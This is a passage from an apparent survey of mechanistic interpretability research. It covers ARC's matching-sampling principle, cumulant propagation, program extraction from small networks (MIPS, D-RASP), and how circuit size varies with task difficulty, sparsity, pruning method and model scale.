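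Sampling is a crude way to estimate the accuracy, but it is hard to beat. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take about 29 million, a trivial amount for a modern computer, and typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. This margin depends only on the accuracy and the number of runs, so sampling works equally well whether or not anyone understands the network. To match it with the same 29 million multiplications, a mechanistic estimate has to account for everything in the weights that shifts the accuracy by more than about 0.2 points. A hundred times as much computation makes sampling ten times as precise, so the mechanistic estimate has to improve as much.

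A single estimate could come close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy noticeably, and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be better but would take more compute.

An estimator may still run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that the rest behave the same way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a simple argument from a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator may adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so if there were a million possible inputs, it would give 0.0001. To give 1, it would need an argument from the network's structure that the output is always 1.

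ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that for every network architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, provided it receives suitable advice about the particular network. The advice is the explanation, and its length can be at most a fixed multiple of the network's size. As the principle was first stated, the advice could simply contain the answer, so ARC added the requirement that the same advice work, on average, for a large set of randomly chosen questions about the network.

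If the principle is true, explanations of this kind never grow explosively relative to the network. People may still be unable to read them, since ARC expects the advice to be in a formal language for an algorithm to use and says it might be as incomprehensible as the network. The principle also remains partly informal, because ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". Good advice also has to be found, so a second version of the principle adds that an algorithm with access to the network's training process can produce the advice in about the time that training takes.

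### Later attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC set other researchers the challenge of matching sampling on the 432-parameter network, and at least two people posted partial analyses in the comments on its announcement. One commenter concentrated on neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, the last of which is not among ARC's five. The input to each was close to

a(δ) × M + b(δ) × max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since the largest appeared. This formula fitted the neurons with an R² of 0.992, meaning that it accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though the figure was nearer 0.95 for some subsets. The commenter had only a partial account of how the weights produce the pattern and had not examined most of the other neurons. The fit also needs a separate pair of coefficients for each neuron and each value of δ. Surprise accounting would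 charge for all of them unless someone derived them from the weights.

The other attempt, by Keane, sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases. Removing almost any neuron reduced accuracy sharply, so the unexplained neurons matter too. Keane described the hidden state as moving along a spiral as the network reads the list, with the output weights turning the angle into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

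Keane simplified the problem by setting every number except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100%. Once we know which neurons are on, the remaining steps combine into a single matrix, with a different matrix for each pair of positions. Ten positions give 90 ordered pairs, and the number of cases would grow only with the square of the list's length. However, an explanation of the simplified lists would predict 100% accuracy, so the network's errors on 4.7% of the full lists must depend on the other eight numbers.

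A reply asked Keane to turn the analysis into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. The same objection applies to the R² of 0.992, because the fit describes what the neurons did on a sample of lists, and ARC wants to know why the weights produce that behaviour.

ARC's posts up to late September 2026 include no solution, and nobody else appears to have published one by December. In mid-2026, ARC still described designing good estimators for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

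### Estimates that beat sampling on random networks

ARC made more progress with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Their algorithm estimates a particular network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network.

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, summarizes all the possible inputs with statistics called cumulants and tracks how each layer changes them. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way. The nonlinear step is harder, so the algorithm approximates it with the first few terms of a polynomial series.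 In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions, so the total is nearly Gaussian and the higher-order cumulants matter little.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to a lack of optimisation for hardware.

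The advantage is greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

For these networks, the explanation in ARC's sense is empty, because one general program handles every set of random weights without any advice. However, the summary that the program keeps as it runs does grow. At width 256 there are 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 16.8 million third-order ones, while a network with four hidden layers has only 327,680 weights. A more compact representation reduces the third-order cumulants to a multiple of 65,536 numbers, which is still too many for a person to read.

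Depth is the main weakness. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power of the highest order tracked. If so, doubling the number of layers could multiply the error by eight when the algorithm tracks third-order cumulants. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's LLM-assisted survey of entries to a contest on this problem, cites a measurement in which the third-order method's advantage over sampling fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

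ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, which hosts such competitions. The first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, which closed to entries in October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

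### What training changes

Cumulant propagation ignores high-order cumulants, which are reliably small in a wide random network. Training can change that by adjusting many weights together, so that one particular combination of neurons becomes very important. An algorithm that drops all such combinations would miss the important ones. ARC hopes that advice, updated slightly after every training step, could identify which to keep. ARC compares the results on random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step from one stage of training to the next to be much more difficult.

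The 432-parameter network also differs from the random ones in that it is recurrent and only 16 neurons wide. Matching sampling at high precision on narrow networks is an open problem even when their weights are random. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random multilayer perceptrons, because using the same weights at every step makes meaningful structure far more likely to arise by chance. The success with wide random networks is therefore weak evidence that the smaller, trained one will soon be explained.

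### Is the standard too strict?

Someone who knows that neurons 2 and 4 track the maximum could predict roughly what would happen if one of them failed. It seems odd to say that this person has no explanation until they can also deduce the network's accuracy of 95.3%. For the random networks, by contrast, an algorithm passes ARC's test without giving much insight into what a particular network does.

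ARC accepts part of this. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability", and says it cares more about applications than about understanding for its own sake. It wants to use explanations to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC points out that someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. A partial explanation is much less useful for this, since the unexplained neurons might be the ones that matter in the rare case.

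The objection seems right about the ordinary meaning of "understanding", and ARC seems right that partial understanding can't rule out rare failures. Neither point settles how long an explanation of the 432-parameter network has to be. There is still no method for deriving the network's accuracy from its weights with as little computation as sampling uses. An ARC researcher wrote in a June 2026 overview of the organization's work that ARC had yet to fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

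## Programs extracted automatically from trained networks

ARC expects that explaining its 432-parameter network will take a mostly automatic method. Automatic methods have worked on simpler tasks since at least 2024, and they produce programs that a person can read and run. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) describes MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python code. Out of 62 tasks involving lists of bits or whole numbers, MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32.

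### From a recurrent network to Python

MIPS works in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that does the task with 100% test accuracy, trying five random seeds at each size.
2. It simplifies the weights. Rotating or stretching the hidden state changes none of the outputs if the next layer undoes the change, so many sets of weights amount to the same network. MIPS looks for a set with many zeros and whole numbers.
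3. It runs the network on many inputs and groups the hidden states into clusters. Each cluster becomes one state of a finite state machine, which is a fixed list of states plus a table giving the next state for each state and input. MIPS labels the states with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables, and puts them in a loop.

In the network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. At each position, the extracted program updates the digit and the carry using the two input bits and the old carry. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program, though not the network it came from, is correct for every pair of ten-bit numbers, using hand-written annotations and an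 automatic prover.

Step 2 can make a program much easier to read without making it shorter. Without this step, the program for summing the last five numbers mixes five variables with constants such as 190 and 480. The version produced with step 2 has the same number of lines, but it shifts the last five numbers along by one place and adds them up.

### Where MIPS failed

Several of the 62 tasks form families with a difficulty setting. The last column gives the number of values in the hidden state of the smallest network that MIPS found.

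| Task family | Extracted | Failed | Size of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number k steps back | k = 1 to 5 | none | 2 to 6 |
| Sum of the last k numbers | k = 2 to 7 | none | 2 to 7 |
| Parity of the last k bits | k = 2 and 3 | k = 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Running sum modulo m | m = 3 | m = 4 to 8 | 1 for m = 3, up to 67 for m = 8 |
| Addition in base b | b = 2 | b = 3 to 7 | 2 |
| Most common of m integers | none | m = 2 to 4 | 1, 4 and 21 |
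| Binary division by 3, 5 or 7 | none | all | 2, 4 and 4 |
| Largest or smallest so far | none | both | 1 |

In the top two families, the program gains only one variable and one line each time k rises by one. In the next three, MIPS succeeded only on the easiest versions, but the correct programs for the harder versions would be barely longer. For example, the extracted update for a running sum modulo 3 is `(b+a)%3`, and the modulo 8 version would only replace the 3 with an 8. The failures therefore seem to come from how the networks represent numbers or from the limits of the search, and they don't show that the shortest program got longer.

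One of those limits is that, for tasks on bits, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters. Three bits give eight clusters and 40,320 assignments, while four bits give 16 clusters and about 21 trillion. That may be why MIPS could extract a program for the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four.

Across the benchmark's 62 networks, network size is a poor predictor of whether MIPS succeeds. MIPS failed on every task that needed more than seven hidden values, but it also failed on finding the running maximum, which needed only one. The kind of calculation is a better predictor. MIPS succeeded on 22 of the 24 networks whose output is a linear function of the hidden state, but on only 10 of the other 38.

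Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. Some networks are nearly finite state machines, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fits exactly. Others aren't finite state machines. For example, the networks that find the most common integer track continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues translate transformers into D-RASP, their own dialect of RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a transformer-like programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021. A program starts with two variables, one recording which symbol is at each position and the other recording the position itself. It has four kinds of operation:

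- *Select* compares two variables and scores how much each position should attend to each earlier one.
- *Aggregate* turns those scores into attention weights and uses them to average a variable over positions.
- An *element-wise operation* transforms variables at each position separately, as neurons do.
- *Project* turns a variable into scores for the possible answers.

A program for finding the most frequent letter in a string needs only three lines. It averages the symbol variable over all positions to get each letter's share of the string, uses these shares as scores, and outputs the letter with the highest score.

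Converting a RASP program into a transformer is easier than extracting a program from one. Existing software compiles the program into weights, although *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the compiled networks often have more layers than necessary. Huang and colleagues trained networks by standard methods and extract programs from them, though these networks might not contain a short program.

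Their translation relies on the fact that a transformer's residual stream is a sum. Each term in the sum becomes a separate variable. The obstacle is layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on all the terms together, so they can't be handled one by one. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division with negligible effect on the network's behaviour:

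(x − mean) / (standard deviation) × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

Here γ and β are learned weights, and γ′ is the new constant. They call this the linear layer-norm assumption. They prove that if it holds exactly, some D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network. Baroni and colleagues had already shown that fine-tuning can make language models satisfy it with little loss of performance.

### How fast the unpruned program grows

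The exact program is usually far too long to read. Suppose there are m variables before a layer with H attention heads. The layer keeps all m, each head adds an averaged copy of every one, and the neurons add one more, so the new total is

m + Hm + 1 = (H + 1)m + 1.

With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 11, 56, 281 and then 1,406 over four layers. The line count grows faster, because each head needs a separate select line for every pair of variables.

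The code in Huang and colleagues' appendix uses the same recurrence. But the program lengths they report come from a variant that splits the neuron layer into a separate operation for each input. This makes the pieces easier to interpret but doubles the number of variables at every layer, so with four heads the number grows tenfold each time. Running their code for both versions gives these lengths:

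| Layers, with four heads each | Variables | Lines | Lines with neurons split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 38 | 56 |
| 2 | 56 | 612 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 281 | 13,606 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 1,406 | 331,700 | 16,201,616 |

(The 56 variables after two layers and the 56 lines for one layer are a coincidence.)

The split program grows explosively with the network's depth, and the formula for its length includes neither the task nor the network's width. A standard transformer with four layers and a width of 256 has about 3.2 million weights, and its split program has about five times as many lines. Before Huang and colleagues prune it, the program is a translation of the network and doesn't compress it.

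### What is left after pruning

To prune a program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates so that as many as possible close while the program's outputs stay similar to the network's. A closed gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant. They prune large groups of lines first, so they never have to write out all 16 million. They then try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with named patterns, such as "attend to the previous position".

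Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network agree at every position that counted in training. Huang and colleagues keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

| Task | Layers and heads | Lines | Match after pruning | Match after naming patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common of two bits | 1 and 1 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent letter | 1 and 4 | 3 | 98% | 99% |
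| Most frequent letter | 4 and 4 | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Sort a list | 1 and 1 | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 4 and 1 | 7 | 97% | 97% |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 2 and 2 | about 20 | 92% | 80% |
| Copy a list with no repeated pair | 2 and 4 | 9 | 94% | 91% |
| Count from one number to another | 1 and 4 | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Count from one number to another | 2 and 4 | 11 | 94% | 86% |

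Two of these programs end up below 90%. Huang and colleagues still count them as successes because the pruned versions passed before the last step.

The programs for the most frequent letter are equally short, even though the unpruned programs for the two networks had 56 and 16,201,616 lines. The program doesn't get longer when the number of symbols rises from two to 26, but it does when the task involves three majority votes instead of one. For three votes, one network's program has 7 lines, while the other's has about 20 and lower fidelity.

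The nine-line program for copying a list with no repeated pair is much larger than it looks, because one line compares triples of symbols. With 16 symbols there are 4,096 triples, so the line's table has 16.8 million entries, one for each pair of triples. That is about ten times as many entries as the network has weights. With 32 symbols the table would have over a billion. Yet one sentence describes the rule behind the table for any number of symbols: the program finds the place in the original list right after the two symbols it just wrote, and copies what is there.

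In the published programs, named patterns replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the neuron operations. To understand the rest, a reader has to inspect heat maps of learned tables or examples of what an operation does.

### Short programs and longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They were checking a conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program can do the task. The intuition is that a short program can't contain separate instructions for each length, so one that works at length 50 should also work at length 150.

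Their results on 11 algorithmic tasks fit the conjecture well. Of the 31 networks in the main results, 13 were at least 90% accurate at lengths 101 to 150. The method decompiled all 13 and none of the other 18. Ten of those 18 are unfinished versions of two networks, saved during training, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds.

Erratic behaviour on long inputs explains only some of the failures. Six of the networks that failed to generalise were almost perfect at the trained lengths. Huang and colleagues tried to extract programs that matched these six at the trained lengths only, and succeeded with three. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero once they replaced the layer normalisation, so the method can't always simplify the mechanism behind a network's correct answers.

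The link is weaker for formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks generalised on 14 of the 17 languages, and the method worked on 9 of those 14. It worked for strings of *a*s whose length is a multiple of two but failed for multiples of four, even though that network generalised perfectly.

One of the languages is balanced brackets with a limit on how deeply they nest. Extraction worked for limits of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3, and the shortest program, at four lines, was for a limit of 4. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. There is only one start marker, so its share is the unit for counting. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼. The difference between the opening and closing shares is ¼, which equals the start marker's share, so one bracket is open. The program allows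 another opening bracket as long as the difference is less than four times the start marker's share. In principle, the program for a limit of 12 could differ only in that number, but the extracted one is somewhat more complicated because the network gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight.

MIPS and D-RASP also succeed on nearly opposite tasks. MIPS extracted a one-line update for the parity of all the bits so far, while the best of Huang and colleagues' transformers on parity fell from 94% accuracy at the trained lengths to 63% at the longest. MIPS also found the two-variable program for binary addition, on which the best transformer got only half the answers right even at the trained lengths. But MIPS failed on every task that involved finding the most common symbol, which takes three lines in D-RASP. Attention is good at averaging, while a recurrent network can easily flip a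 bit at each step, so a growth rate measured on one architecture may not hold for the same task on another.

### Which networks get measured

For each task, Huang and colleagues trained transformers with 108 combinations of settings and kept the one that generalised best. This suited their aim of finding out whether trained transformers ever contain short programs. But the networks they kept are the ones most likely to be simple, so the results are much less useful for measuring how program size grows as tasks get harder.

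They also retrained ten networks from different random seeds on each of eight tasks, which gives some idea of how unusual the chosen networks were. For the most frequent letter, the more common bit and sorting, all ten generalised and all ten yielded programs. For counting, only one did. Generalising and having an extractable program usually go together, but each can occur without the other. None of the ten networks for the interleaved majority votes generalised, although an earlier network with the same settings had, yet the method decompiled two of them. It failed to decompile three networks that did generalise, on the task of copying lists without repeated pairs.

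Reporting only the programs that were successfully extracted can hide most of the growth in program size. Suppose all ten networks for an easy task have 5-line programs. On a harder version, one network has a 6-line program and the other nine would need 500 lines each, so extraction fails on them. The published average would rise from 5 lines to 6, while the true average would rise to about 451. Michaud and colleagues' results have a similar bias, because the team dropped every task that its networks couldn't learn perfectly and looked for the smallest network on each of the rest.

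A failed extraction doesn't prove that the explanation is long. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program if the layer-norm assumption doesn't hold. However, when they restored the original layer normalisation and pruned again, most of the networks whose extraction had failed still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90%.

To measure growth properly, researchers would need to vary one difficulty setting, train many networks at each value, and record each failed extraction as "longer than we could find" instead of leaving it out. The bracket languages come closest, but they have only one network per nesting limit and the networks differ in size, so they don't give a usable curve.

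### One circuit for addition, or several

Researchers who study an existing language model can't pick the training run that generalises best on each task, but they can ask whether the model handles all sizes of a task in the same way. If it does, one explanation covers every size. If it uses a separate mechanism for each combination of lengths, explaining how it adds two numbers of up to eight digits takes 64 explanations, and for numbers of up to sixteen digits it takes 256.

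Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with one sub-task for each of the 64 combinations. For each sub-task, Sun estimated how much ablating each of the model's 79,000 or so edges would hurt its answers. Sun calls the result a soft circuit because it ranks every edge by importance instead of classifying each edge as in or out of the circuit. Sun then compared the rankings for each pair of sub-tasks using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

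With a correlation of 0.6 as the cutoff, the sub-tasks fall into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same number of digits
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The count of five families depends heavily on the cutoff. At 0.4 there is only one family, and close to 1 each of the 64 sub-tasks is its own family. About 80% of the families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so 0.6 is near the start of the range where the count rises fastest. A separate method, which plots similar circuits close together and uses no cutoff, showed much the same groups.

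Accuracy also differed between the families. Swapping the two numbers changed the model's accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, even though the sum is the same, with better results when the longer number came first. Within a family, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got longer. Sun fitted exponential curves to two of the families, and the curves explained over 99% of the variation, though each has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only about eight points.

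Four of the five families depend on how the two lengths compare, and only one depends on a particular length. Sun didn't test numbers longer than eight digits, but if the pattern continued, the number of mechanisms to explain might stay at about five however long the numbers got. The experiment also can't show whether each mechanism gets bigger, because the circuits Sun extracted for closer comparison all contain the 200 highest-ranked components, whatever the sub-task.

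Using different circuits can be appropriate. Sun gave phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, logical expressions with and without parentheses. If the only operator is "not", parentheses never change the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits when they were present, and its performance dropped by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", so that parentheses could change the answer, the circuits again differed but performance held steady. To interpret a change of circuit, a researcher therefore has to know beforehand whether the task calls for one.

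Sun also found more stable circuits in two larger models when they reasoned step by step about whether sports statements were plausible. However, the sub-tasks were random fifths of the dataset, so the result shows how much a circuit varies between samples and doesn't show how circuits change with difficulty.

Two different circuits can also carry out the same algorithm, and Sun's comparison of edges wouldn't detect this. Huang and colleagues' ten networks for finding the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs but yielded a single program. Gemma's five families might likewise share an algorithm that runs through different edges. In that case, a full explanation would need to describe the algorithm only once and list where each family runs it.

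## Circuit size in language models tested on simple tasks

To find out whether harder tasks need larger circuits, researchers have to fix how well a circuit must perform and let its size vary, whereas Sun fixed the size. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fixed the required performance for 20 small programming tasks, using language models they had trained to have very few connections.

### Training with most weights at zero

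The models are transformers trained on Python code, and most have eight layers. After every training step, the training program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the list kept for each token). This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels.

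The model keeps one dense part, a separate table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, none of which count towards a circuit's size.

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations. It might have to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, choose between one closing bracket and two, or put a colon after `while True` but not after `return True`. To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues train adjustable gates, much as Huang and colleagues did for their programs. But they attach the gates to nodes instead of connections and judge the result by its loss on the task. They use mean ablation, with averages taken over the training data. The target loss of 0.15 means giving the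 right continuation a probability of about 86%, while guessing would give a loss of 0.69. The search takes 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

The roughly 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models is an average over the tasks, and it held at every target loss that Gao and colleagues tried. Widening a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it better at predicting code and made its circuits smaller. Allowing more nonzero weights at a fixed width also improved prediction, but it made the circuits larger. Longer training generally improved prediction and enlarged the circuits too.

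When widening a network gives a circuit with fewer edges, the circuit's description shrinks slightly less than the edge count does. A description of a sparse network has to record where the nonzero weights are as well as their values, and each location takes more bits in a larger network. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each location takes about 11 bits. In a network ten times larger with the same number of nonzero weights, each takes about three bits more.

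### Three circuits read by hand

The network closes a string using two neurons in its first layer and a later attention head. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

The bracket circuit distinguishes nested lists from flat ones. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, which gives a rough measure of depth. Another head activates only when that average is high enough for a nested list. The circuit for a variable's type uses the two lookups described in section 1, in a version of the task where the variable always has the same name.

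| Task | Steps | Size of the circuit | Edges between its parts and the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 2 | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41, including the 9 |
| Counting brackets | 3 | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283, plus 1,217 in omitted parts |
| Tracking a variable's type | 2 | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The circuit for counting brackets has four edges, fewer than the circuit for closing quotes, although Gao and colleagues call counting brackets the more complex task. The four edges come from a simplified drawing, for which the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons and strengthened the remaining nodes to compensate. The omitted parts mostly repeated or rescaled a signal that the circuit already had. Including them would raise the number of components to explain from six to 65.

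Counting the edges between each circuit and the rest of the network puts the tasks in a more plausible order, with closing quotes lowest and counting brackets highest. But this count measures how entangled a circuit is with the rest of the network, and so how hard it would be to find without already having the task in mind. Gao and colleagues use the count this way, and they are optimistic about finding the quotation circuit without task-specific data but doubtful about the other two. There are only three circuits, they come from two differently built models, and they were chosen because they looked simple, so they can't establish that either count tracks difficulty.

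The bracket circuit shows that the explanation of a fixed network can stay the same length as its inputs get harder, because the network keeps using the same method until the method fails. This network averages the open brackets over all the tokens, so two open brackets give 0.1 among 20 tokens but 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that it would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

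Gao and colleagues report only average circuit sizes for the full set of tasks, so their results don't show whether circuits grow with the number of steps. They have released the pruned circuits, and measuring the circuit size for each task would be a useful start. The most informative comparison might be between the two versions of the variable-type task, one where the name is always `current` and one where it changes, because they differ in only one requirement. Few pairs among the 20 tasks are that similar. Still, two versions are too few to show how circuit size changes across a range of difficulty.

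### What sparse training costs

For the same ability, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers, so when a block has only a few nonzero weights, most of the work is wasted on zeros. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap but not close it. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still list as a challenge in their November 2026 review.

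Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, because it describes everything at the level of single neurons and weights. People might need automated tools to read these circuits. On pessimistic assumptions, capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. On the harder of the 20 tasks, some concepts already remain spread across several nodes that also do other jobs.

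### How much the pruning method matters

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one for matching a pronoun to a name and for a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

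Circuit size depended heavily on the pruning method. Matching "he" or "she" to a name took about ten nodes when Drori set removed nodes to zero, but about 100 when they were set to their average values, the method Gao and colleagues use. Pruning also shrinks the activations, and the network's normalisation step then magnifies those that remain, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori held the normalisation at its original strength, the circuits became much larger.

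Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the training data would have taught the model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The nonsense task took three times as many nodes as the real one, which is somewhat reassuring. But circuit size changed by a factor of ten depending on whether pruned activations were replaced with zeros or averages, so a modest rise in size between tasks means little unless the pruning method is identical.

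In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, the rules worked reliably for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights, compared with 1.5% for a dense model trained on simple stories and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

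This is good evidence that sparse weights are easier to describe, but 85% of them still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. A description with one rule per weight would grow in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, however simple each rule was.

### From sparse models back to ordinary ones

A short explanation of a sparse model may not carry over to a dense model that does the same task. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on `while True` and `return True` worked less well. Both tests used four-layer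 models, and they call the results preliminary.

Making an existing model sparse can also change how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most of a model's attention connections. On the Mary-and-John task and one other, only 40–50% of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after this training. The new circuit is partly a different mechanism, so its size isn't a reliable guide to the old one's.

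Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights by replacing each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. This creates intermediate units that each read from a few inputs and write to a few outputs. They did this for all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small, then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights, and used less than 1% as much training text.

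Circuits from the two kinds of model were about the same size on two of the four tasks. On the other two, including the Mary-and-John task, removing the sparse-trained model's circuit hardly hurt the model's performance, so a small circuit there doesn't show that the model used little of its network. Yan and colleagues also factorised a single matrix in larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, and needed fewer edges than rival methods at the same fidelity.

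Factorising matrices in GPT-2 into sparser factors gave smaller circuits for the same behaviour, though these reproduced the original model modestly less accurately. Two exact factorisations that were not sparse gave larger circuits. Much of a circuit's measured size therefore depends on how the researcher chooses to factorise the matrix.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits neuron activity instead of weights. In its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at once. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. Each circuit covers a single prompt, and the neuron counts leave out attention components, so these sizes can't be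 compared with the dozen nodes in the circuit for closing quotes.

### The same task in larger models

All these experiments change the task or the method of description. Another way to study growth is to keep the task fixed and make the model larger. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data at many sizes. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they looked for the circuit with the fewest edges that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The tasks were the Mary and John task, matching a pronoun to a name, choosing a singular or plural verb, and completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. All but the weakest model ended up about equally good at them.

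Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both the Mary and John task and the verb task, and 0.6 for the pronoun task. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation must be at least about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only the result for years is significant. The node counts are also averages that include circuits from early in training, when the models could hardly do the tasks. And a correlation doesn't show how fast circuits grow. A circuit that gains one node each time the model doubles in size could have as high a correlation as one that doubles too.

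The algorithm changed much less than the circuit. In the Mary and John task, the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all used heads that suppress the repeated name and heads that copy the other one, though the smallest of these models lacked one kind of head that the others used to detect repetition. During training, individual heads sometimes stopped performing a step and others began performing it, but the steps stayed the same. As models grow, a description of the steps could therefore stay about the same length, while a list of the heads that carry out each step gets longer.

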